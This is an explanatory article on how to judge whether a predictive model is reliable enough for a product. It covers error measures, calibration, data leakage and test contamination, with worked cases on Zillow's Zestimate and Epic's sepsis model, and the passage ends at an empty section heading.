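# Criteria for deciding whether a predictive model is trustworthy enough to embed in a commercial product

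## What it means to rely on a model's prediction

A predictive model turns input data into an estimate of something unknown, such as a future event or an unobserved value. Companies build these estimates into ordinary products. A property website shows a price for a house that is not for sale. Hospital record software warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Banks score borrowers on their chance of default, and insurers look up a flood risk for each address. On the screen, such an output looks like a measurement, but it is a modelled number, which is a quantity that people see or use as a fact even though a model produced it and nobody measured it.

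Whether a company can rely on a model's prediction depends on what it wants the prediction for. A model's intended use consists of the decision its output will inform, the cases it covers, when it will be used and what information it will have at that point. For example, a sepsis model's intended use might be to tell the nurse in charge, each hour, which adult patients on the ward to examine next, based on what is in the record at that hour. "Predict sepsis" is not an intended use because it specifies none of these details. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask about a medical AI tool, starting with which decision the tool changes. Under the guide, a tool is not ready if nobody can explain what should happen differently when its output appears.

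Ground truth is the recorded outcome against which testers score a prediction, such as the price a house sold for or the diagnosis a patient later received. It can be missing, as when a house never sells, or recorded wrongly. According to the forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, forecasters mostly ignore the errors in their observations, which causes little trouble when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. A baseline is the simple rule, existing model or human practice that a new model must beat. A crude baseline in weather forecasting is to predict that tomorrow will be like today.

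### The basic measures

The natural way to measure the error in a price prediction is by how far it is from the sale price. If a model values a house at $430,000 and the house sells for $400,000, the absolute error is $30,000, and the absolute percentage error is 7.5% of the sale price. The median percentage error is the middle value across all the houses in a test, with half the estimates closer than that and half further off. It doesn't measure how large the errors in the worse half are, so valuers also report P10, the share of estimates within 10% of the sale price.

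Yes-or-no outcomes need other measures. For example, suppose a model sorts 1,000 hypothetical hospital patients, 50 of whom go on to develop sepsis, into three levels of risk.

| Risk stated by the model | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 1% | 600 | 5 | 595 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The hospital has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the product acts. Suppose only the 100 patients at 30% set off an alert. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, is then 30 out of 50, or 60%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag, is 880 out of 950, or 93%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis, is 30%, so seven alerts in ten are false. If the hospital lowers the threshold to include the 5% group, the same model's sensitivity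 rises to 90%, while its specificity drops to 63% and its PPV to 11%.

PPV also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, on a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the higher threshold would produce about 79 alerts, of which 6 would be right, giving a PPV of under 8%.

AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table yields 47,500 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without (50 times 950). The model orders 40,000 of them correctly, counting each tie as half, so its AUC is 0.84. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

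Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. At the higher threshold, the model is correct for about 91% of patients, while a rule that never raises an alert is correct for about 95%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* gives the same warning about screening for rare conditions, where a model that predicts "no disease" for everyone has high accuracy but no clinical value.

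### Four properties that come apart

People call a model "accurate" on the strength of any of these measures, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Accuracy on average means that errors are small, or cancel out, over a large batch. Suppose a valuation model puts half of a batch of similar houses 20% too high and the other half 20% too low. An investor could rely on its total for 1,000 of them because the errors would cancel out, but an owner selling one house could not rely on its valuation. The owner needs reliability case by case, which means that large errors are rare and not concentrated in a recognisable group, such as rural houses. An overall score can hide large errors in such a group. The CAWCR guide warns that pooling unlike cases biases a score towards the most commonly sampled conditions.

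The probabilities or ranges attached to a model's estimates should also match what then happens. Statisticians call this property calibration, and weather forecasters call it reliability. A model that gives every patient in the table a 5% risk is well calibrated, since 5% of them do develop sepsis, but it doesn't help decide whom to examine, and its AUC is 0.5. A model can also have a high AUC and be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although the probabilities would then be too low to justify major surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

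*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much it benefits people who make decisions with it. Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy in *Decisions, decisions…!*: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." In the CAWCR guide's example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but has little value. A forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly, yet it may still be very valuable to the forecaster who has to write the public bulletin.

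A model can be useful even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women awaiting surgery, 434 of whom had cancer. It ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low: 23% more women had cancer than they implied. Doctors often choose more extensive surgery when the probability of cancer reaches 10%, which amounts to accepting nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without. Subtracting one ninth of a detected cancer for each false alarm gives a net benefit of about 396, compared with about 383 if all 894 women had extensive surgery. The model was therefore modestly better than operating extensively on everyone, which the AUC alone could not have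 shown. Van Calster and colleagues hold that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

### Trust in a model for a particular use

The question "Is this model trustworthy?" is incomplete unless it specifies how the model's output will be used. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws on Michael Kane's account of validity in testing, which treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the instrument that produces it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar point for banks, stating that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

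An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's market value. The best-known American example is the Zestimate, which the property website Zillow publishes for more than 110 million homes. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* describes the figure as a free starting point that cannot replace an appraisal, which is a licensed professional's valuation. In *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, the estate agent Dan Firks reports that Zillow's median error as of August 2026 was 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off it. On a $400,000 house, 7.20% is about $29,000. A curious owner can tolerate an error of that size, because nothing happens until the owner consults an agent or visits comparable houses.

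If a lender's software uses the same number to advance 80% of a home's estimated value, an estimate that is 20% too high for a $400,000 house produces a loan of $384,000 and leaves a safety margin of $16,000 instead of $80,000. The better of the two published error rates will not help the lender much. As Firks explains, Zillow computes it from the last estimate before a sale goes pending, when the model already has the seller's asking price among its inputs. A homeowner who wants to refinance has no asking price. Zillow also invites owners to correct the facts about their homes, which may change the estimate. That is a sensible way to improve the records on a website, but in a loan application it would let the borrower inflate the collateral's estimated value.

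American law also makes requirements depend on how a model is used. One rule covers automated valuation models (AVMs) that lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use to value a borrower's main home. It applies when a lender uses an AVM to decide on a loan, but not when the lender uses one to monitor loans it has already made. The rule took effect on October 1, 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage originators and secondary market participants take note*. The CFPB's *Fast Facts* (2024), a summary from the US consumer finance regulator, lists the rule's five standards, none of which sets a maximum error. Firms must have controls designed to make the estimates worthy of a high level of confidence, prevent data tampering, and keep people with a stake in the result from influencing it. The controls must also provide for checks on randomly chosen valuations and for compliance with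 anti-discrimination law.

None of this rules out relying on an AVM for lending. *Digital valuations rival full inspections on accuracy* (Martin, 2026) reports figures from the property data company Cotality on 1.17 million Australian lending records. AVMs and desktop valuations came within 10% of the benchmark about as often as full inspections did. This evidence comes from a vendor and concerns average accuracy. If lenders reserve harder-to-value properties for full inspection, the comparison also covers different kinds of houses. Still, the figures come from lending, unlike those from Zillow's website.

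### From a test score to reliance

A test score can serve two purposes, which *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) separates: to tell a better learning algorithm from a poorer one, or to predict what will happen when a particular model goes to work among people and other software. A company that wants to put a model into a product needs the latter, and a good score gets it there only with the help of further premises. Written out, the argument runs:

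1. The testers scored the model on unseen cases, and gave it only the information it will have in use.
2. The score measures the outcome and the unit on which the product acts.
3. The product's cases resemble the test cases.
4. The stated uncertainty matches the observed error.
5. The remaining errors cost less than the model gains, and no available alternative does better.
6. All this stays true after release.
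7. Therefore the company can rely on the model's output for this use.

The argument needs every premise, and each can fail while the score itself stays perfectly correct.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that a model often looks excellent on the data its developers built it from and much worse on separate data, even from the same population. Test results can also be misleading if the test includes information the model won't have in use. For example, a valuation test that includes the asking price overstates how well the model will do on houses with no asking price.

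A score may also measure something the product does not act on. Each sepsis alert interrupts nurses, but testers may score the model by patient and count it as correct if any alert during a long stay preceded the diagnosis. The score can then look fine even if most alerts are pointless. Testers can choose the wrong outcome, too. The dispute over the Epic sepsis model, an alert in widely used American hospital software, was partly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

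A model can become less accurate when the product meets cases unlike those it was developed on. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC fell from 0.76 on the developers' data to 0.64 on outside data. About a third of the fall arose because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. The paper also describes a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who matched on characteristics such as age and on hospital details such as the type of scanner, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. A hospital with different scanners and routines therefore has little reason to expect an AUC of 0.78.

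Miscalibration can cause harm when a decision depends on a risk threshold. If a clinic offers a biopsy to every man whose predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%, and the model overstates risk, many men will have a biopsy they did not need. Price predictions usually express uncertainty as a range, such as the likely sale prices that Zillow gives with its estimate. A seller can plan around the range only after learning how often actual sale prices fall inside such ranges.

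The harm caused by a wrong prediction depends on how the product uses it. An error that matters little to a homeowner browsing prices becomes a loss for a firm that buys houses at modelled prices, as it did at Zillow Offers, Zillow's former home-buying business. In a hospital, a model that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than a nurse's own judgement or an older score the hospital already has.

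Finally, a model can become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In a study covering 2001 to 2011 in Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate. A model can also become less accurate because people act on its predictions, as Van Calster and colleagues point out in the same 2023 article. If sepsis alerts lead to early treatment, fewer of the patients with high scores develop sepsis, and the model appears to overestimate risk when its scores are compared with the hospital's records.

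## Held-out tests and leaked information

Developers can most easily measure a model's accuracy on the data they used to build it, but that figure nearly always overstates how accurate the model will be on new data. Software fits a house valuation model by adjusting its internal numbers until its estimates come as close as possible to the recorded prices. Those prices reflect patterns that recur across sales, such as what an extra bedroom adds in that town, and circumstances peculiar to one sale, such as a seller in a hurry. Matching the effects of either reduces the error. A flexible model can match many of the peculiar effects, but this doesn't help it value the next house, whose sale will have its own peculiarities. A program that simply stored every past sale would reproduce those prices exactly but couldn't estimate the price of any other house.

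### Dividing the data

A held-out test scores the model on cases that nobody used to build or choose it. Developers usually split their data into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to compare versions and settings, and a test set to score the finished model, ideally once. The validation score is not a reliable final figure because if a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the lowest validation error, some of that version's lead is luck and will not carry over to new cases. The test score becomes unreliable in the same way if a company repeatedly uses the test set to choose among models.

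Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce data. Developers split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. The average score describes their method of building a model more than any one finished model. The score is valid only if they redo every step in each round, including choosing inputs and filling in missing values. Forecasts need a different arrangement, because ordinary cross-validation would often train a model on later data and score it on earlier data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to move a window forward through time and always score the model on a period after its training data. Developers can save money by keeping the training data fixed and moving only the forecast period.

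A random split also assumes that the cases are unrelated, but often they aren't, since patients return to hospital and customers take out second loans. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study of tissue samples with data from the same patients in both the training and test sets. The test therefore didn't support the study's claim that the model could predict gene mutations in new patients. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all the data from each patient, customer or property in either the training set or the test set. Block cross-validation does the same with larger units, such as whole districts.

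How strictly to group records depends on the model's intended use. An AVM often has a house's previous sale price among its inputs, so its training data can include earlier sales of a test house but not later ones. A sepsis model for first-time patients should be tested only on patients who are absent from its training data.

### Inputs as they stood at the time

A clean split between training and test data does not help if the inputs contain information from after the time of prediction. Leakage is information that a model has in testing but will not have in use. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, deliberately built models that depended on it. They split records of 422,534 hospital admissions by date, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and removed from the validation and test sets every patient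 who appeared in the training set. The only inputs were diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing. Three types of model predicted which patients would die in hospital with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98, better than published models that used the same data and many more inputs.

The codes included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care. Coders finalise them only after the stay is over, so a doctor who wanted a prediction on the second day would not have had them. The test was careful by the usual standards of data splitting, but its result was still worthless for care. The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 well-cited studies predicting the outcome of a hospital stay from two public databases used diagnosis codes from the same stay, although the databases' documentation warns against it. Both databases are unusually well documented. Ramadan and colleagues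 suspect that private data are no better, but have no evidence either way.

To avoid leakage, developers fix the moment of prediction and then rebuild every input as it stood at that moment. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored an item, because documentation lags behind events. If a laboratory result is timestamped 8 a.m. but reached the record at noon, a test of a 9 a.m. prediction should leave it out. Even a flag that marks a condition as present on admission can't be used, because coders add it after assigning the codes. Some data can't be rebuilt at all. Diagnosis codes, for example, generally have no timestamps, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*.

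House valuations present a similar problem. Zillow shows a history of past Zestimates for each home, but according to Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, it produces that history by running its newest algorithm on old data, not by recording what the website displayed. Zillow states that a 2019 sale could never influence a 2018 Zestimate in this history. That keeps later facts out of the inputs, but Zillow's engineers still designed the algorithm with years of hindsight, so when scored against old sale prices, the history may look more accurate than the estimates people saw at the time. Fu and colleagues collected the displayed figures themselves, about every two weeks for two years.

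### What a test of a given size can establish

Suppose a model is right on 360 of 400 test cases, or 90%. If the test cases are an independent random sample of the cases the product will handle, the standard error of that accuracy is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400, which is 0.015. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 87% to 93%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it to 1 point takes nine times as many, or 3,600.

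The uncertainty in a performance figure depends on how many cases that figure is based on. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital patients, only 50 developed sepsis, so the model's sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Kapoor and Narayanan found a more extreme case among studies that predict civil war. One model had an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. The model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives in the same study. Of the 12 civil-war studies whose code they could examine, nine compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty.

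A test with no failures also has a margin of error. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 300 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million predictions. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a company needs about 30,000 cases with no failures.

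These calculations are unreliable when the cases are related. Four hundred hourly scores from ten patients contain far less information than one score from each of 400 patients. The calculations also account only for chance error. If leaked information has biased a test, adding cases narrows the margin of error without removing the bias.

### Kinds of leakage and how common they are

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight kinds under three headings. The examples below, apart from the one about hypertension, are hypothetical.

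| Heading | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mixed | No test set | A vendor reports the error on the sales it used to fit the model |
| | Joint preparation | Developers fill in missing floor areas with an average that includes the test houses |
| | Joint choice of inputs | Developers pick the 20 laboratory tests most closely linked to sepsis across all patients, and only then split the data |
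| | Duplicates | The same sale arrives from two data feeds and lands on both sides |
| Input not legitimate | Stand-in for the outcome | A model predicts hypertension from the patient's use of drugs for hypertension |
| Test cases unlike those the claim is about | Data from the future | A model trained on 2025 sales is scored on 2023 sales |
| | Related cases | Two stays by one patient fall on opposite sides |
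| | Unrepresentative sample | Testers drop the borderline diagnoses, which are the hardest |

The last kind doesn't fit the usual meaning of leakage well, since no extra information reaches the model. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count it as leakage, but they include it because it inflates scores in the same way. The data alone can't show whether an input is legitimate. Someone has to know how and when the input is produced, as with an antibiotic order in a sepsis model.

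*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews in which researchers found leakage in their own fields. The 2022 version lists 329 affected papers from 20 reviews in 17 fields, and the 2023 journal version lists 294 papers from 22 reviews. Princeton University's running web list of the same name had reached 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields by May 2024. The total probably fell between 2022 and 2023 because the counting became stricter. The 2022 version includes all 62 papers from a radiology review, while the web list includes 16 of them.

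These totals don't measure how common leakage is. In the reviews on the web list, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging, and reviewers may well choose fields where they already suspect problems. But most reviewers didn't check the code behind the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a lower bound. The reviews also cover only scientific research. A company can release a model to a few users and see whether its accuracy holds up, which most scientists can't do.

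Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four of the 12 civil-war studies, the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One study filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two more misused a data set with values already filled in, and another used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the studies, and in the other their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had also inflated the simple models' scores, but the complex models picked up the false patterns more easily. A company that compares models on a leaky test may therefore buy the wrong one and expect too much of it.

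### Asking prices and the Zestimate

These are the national error figures Zillow showed in late 2025 for on-market and off-market homes, based on data from July 28 of that year.

| | On the market | Off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with a Zestimate | 1.9 million | 116.3 million |
| Median error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Within 5% of the sale price | 84.0% | 38.7% |
| Within 10% (P10) | 95.4% | 62.7% |
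| Within 20% | 98.8% | 83.2% |

Firks reports similar medians for August 2026. The lower rows of the table, which matter more to an owner than the medians, show that about one off-market estimate in six misses by more than 20%, compared with roughly one in 85 for listed homes. Accuracy also varies widely by location. The off-market median was 4.27% in Las Vegas and 11.37% in Pittsburgh. Zillow used to publish one pooled figure, which was a poor guide to either group. Real Estate Decoded's *new zillow zestimate accuracy* puts that figure at 4.6% shortly before the company split it into 1.9% for listed homes and 7.7% for off-market homes.

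At least part of the gap between listed and unlisted homes seems to come from leakage, since the asking price is an input for listed homes and is usually close to the sale price. The best evidence is Zillow's *Putting Accuracy in Context*, which compares the same homes at two moments, using 1,951,999 sales from 2016. The median error of the Zestimate was 7.7% when the homes were first listed and 3.6% just before they sold. Differences between listed and unlisted homes can't explain that fall, because the homes were the same. The asking price was off by 4.2% at first and 2.7% at the end, so the final asking price alone was more accurate than the final Zestimate.

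Fu and colleagues observed the mechanism in 39,407 listings in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh between 2019 and 2021. Zestimates moved towards the asking price right after a home went on the market. Zillow and the sellers could have been reacting to the same market news, so the researchers compared homes they had happened to record one day before listing with homes recorded one day after. The Zestimate followed the asking price somewhat more closely after listing, which suggests that the algorithm uses the price directly. A seller knows things about a house that no public record contains, and the asking price reflects some of them.

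But a new listing often brings updated facts about the home as well as an asking price, and the sale is closer, so the market has less time to move. The listed and off-market groups also contain different homes. Zillow switches a home to its off-market valuation after a full year on the market, which removes some of the hardest homes to price from the listed group. The off-market error can be measured only on homes that eventually sold, because the others have no sale price to compare with. Most of the gap probably comes from information that arrives with the listing, but the published figures can't separate the effect of the asking price from the rest.

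A model can fairly use the asking price to estimate the value of a listed home, because the buyer can see that price too. The asking price becomes leakage when a company cites the model's error on listed homes as evidence of its accuracy on unlisted ones. A fair test for unlisted homes compares the last estimate before listing with the eventual sale price. Zillow (2026) used much the same method to study private listings and sales where one agent acts for both sides. It took an earlier Zestimate as the benchmark, excluded homes that were already listed at that time, and adjusted for three months of local price movements.

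Even this test is not fully independent of the model, because sellers and buyers read Zestimates. Fu and colleagues estimate that a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raises the asking price by about 0.66%. After listing, a 1% higher Zestimate is associated with a sale price about 0.26% higher for the same asking price. Some of the agreement between Zestimates and sale prices is therefore due to people acting on the Zestimates.

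### Pretrained models and contaminated tests

Many products now start from a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a very large, general collection of data. The company that buys or downloads the model often can't tell what that collection contained. If a language model is tested on valuing houses that sold in 2023, its training text may have included the listings and sale prices, even if the company held those sales out of its own training data.

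The same problem affects pretrained forecasting models, which developers train on many series of numbers, such as electricity demand or share prices, and then apply to new ones. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 of these models and found 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never been in any model's training data. Some models were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that others used as supposedly unseen test data. Overlaps are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and recombine datasets. A model can also benefit from leaked information without having trained on the test series. For example, training data that include the German stock index during the crash of early 2020 contain a good deal of information about the American index in the same weeks.

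Meyer and colleagues cite documented cases where leakage improved test results by more than 50%. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect in a narrower setting. They checked, value by value, which American rain-gauge records were in the training files of a family of forecasting models called Chronos, and compared these with records from nearby gauges over the same years. The records in the training files were slightly harder to forecast. After they adjusted for this, any advantage from leakage was below about 6% on the models' own measure of error. They also planted copies of records in the training data of several models. Most of the models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to forecast those records noticeably better, and one showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original training would have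 covered each day about once.

This result is reassuring only for rain gauges and Chronos. The study could reliably detect only gaps of 11.5% or more, so its conclusion relies partly on the measured difference having gone the other way. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment with language models in which a single copy of a test set in the training data measurably improved the score. A company that buys a pretrained model has no good reason to assume that leaked data has only a small effect on its own test.

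With language models, testers have tried to get round the problem by asking about past events as if they had not yet happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this goes wrong because the question sometimes gives away the answer. For example, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 was an open question in 2021. But if a tester in 2025 already knows the outcome, the answer must be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

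Web search can also leak later information into a test. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on about 390 questions with known answers. The filters routinely let through pages with later information, which substantially inflated the measured accuracy. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a model's forecasts may still benefit from knowledge of later events even when its reasoning never mentions them.

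A better approach is to score only outcomes from after the training data end. Developers usually publish a cut-off date, but *OracleProto* (2026) describes these dates as workable for testing but not guaranteed. For example, Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 that its cut-off was November. It then gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. They concede that this could have been a guess, because a visit was already under discussion in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the provider does not change the model afterwards or add newer facts to its standing instructions. Paleka and colleagues suggest that testers who rely on the published cut-off instead add a buffer of a few months.

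Newer cases also differ from older ones in other ways. In the rain-gauge study, records from after the models' release were easier to forecast than older ones, and the difference was about twice as large as the effect Yang and colleagues were trying to measure. A change in score on new data is therefore a bad measure of contamination. This matters less to a company, which needs to know how well the model does on new cases but doesn't need to explain why the old score was higher.

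*fev-bench* (2025), which presents a set of forecasting tests, identifies two designs that eliminate leakage entirely. In one, the organisers keep the test data secret, but then they must limit the number of attempts, and developers can't see where their model fails. In the other, developers submit predictions before the outcomes exist, as in the live contests ForecastBench and FutureX. They then have to wait a few days for the outcome of a sepsis alert, some months for a house sale, and possibly years for a loan default.

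## Choosing the outcome and the unit to score

A test can be free of leakage and still measure the wrong thing. Before calculating a score, testers have to decide what counts as the outcome, when it begins, and whether to score the model per patient or per prediction. These choices can produce very different results for the same model, as they did for the Epic Sepsis Model.

Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of these stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, and the model missed two thirds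 of all patients who developed it.

Results from other hospitals were mostly closer to Michigan's figure than to Epic's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUC of 0.65. One study covered nine hospitals, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The other two come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so they are not independent. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

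### Billing codes and clinical definitions

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed mainly about how to define the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, such as signs of inflammation and failing organs, and accepted a diagnosis code only when such signs supported it. They scored only predictions made before sepsis began.

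Both AUCs can be correct because they measure success at different tasks, and Singh does not accuse Epic of miscalculating. A finance department forecasting how many stays it would bill as sepsis could reasonably rely on Epic's figure, but a nurse deciding which patient to examine next could not, because Epic's outcome was sepsis that clinicians had recognised, dated to when they recognised it, and clinicians miss some cases.

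A separate study of the first version also supports this explanation. It used diagnosis codes as the outcome and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). That study may have differed from Michigan's in other ways too, so it doesn't prove that the definition explains the whole gap.

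### Predictions from after doctors had acted

The first version of the model also had antibiotics among its inputs, so an antibiotic order could both raise a patient's score and mark the start of the sepsis that the score was meant to predict. Prasad (2023) calls it incorporation bias when an input to a model also helps to define the outcome. Such a model can do well on old records by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but the doctor learns nothing new from this. Alerts are most useful for patients whom doctors have not yet treated. In the study of 38,455 hospitalisations, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

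In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the first version depended on doctors' suspicions. They scored the model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later predictions. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.

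| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Most tests include every prediction made before the criteria are met, so they count many predictions in the model's favor that came too late to matter. When those late predictions were excluded, the model ranked patients slightly worse than random guessing would.

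Part of the fall occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing assessments and patient history, but no orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, so scarce early data could account for more than half of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47. The cause matters to engineers who want to improve the model, but much less to a hospital deciding whether to use it, because either way the score is uninformative when a warning would help.

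### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, hospitals can train it on their own patients' records, and its target is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the patient's organs start to fail around the same time.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems. At each system, they set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

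| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The same score meant different things at different hospitals. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer.

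The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, which means the model caught about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

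Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. It also depended much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, Version 2's AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

This is good evidence that a hospital still running version 1 should consider switching, but version 2 had two advantages in the test that version 1 lacked. Each site had tuned version 2 to its own past patients, and the test used the outcome that version 2 was built to predict. Version 2 also sent the alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which help make the patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, though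 the share of patients with sepsis did not rise after the switch.

Moving from billing codes to clinical criteria made the outcome more meaningful, but it still depends partly on what doctors noticed. To apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, software has to infer a doctor's suspicion of infection from orders, in this study a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody ever treats therefore does not count as a case. If the model flags such a patient, the test records a false alarm, even though a hospital would want that alert.

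### One score per stay or one per prediction

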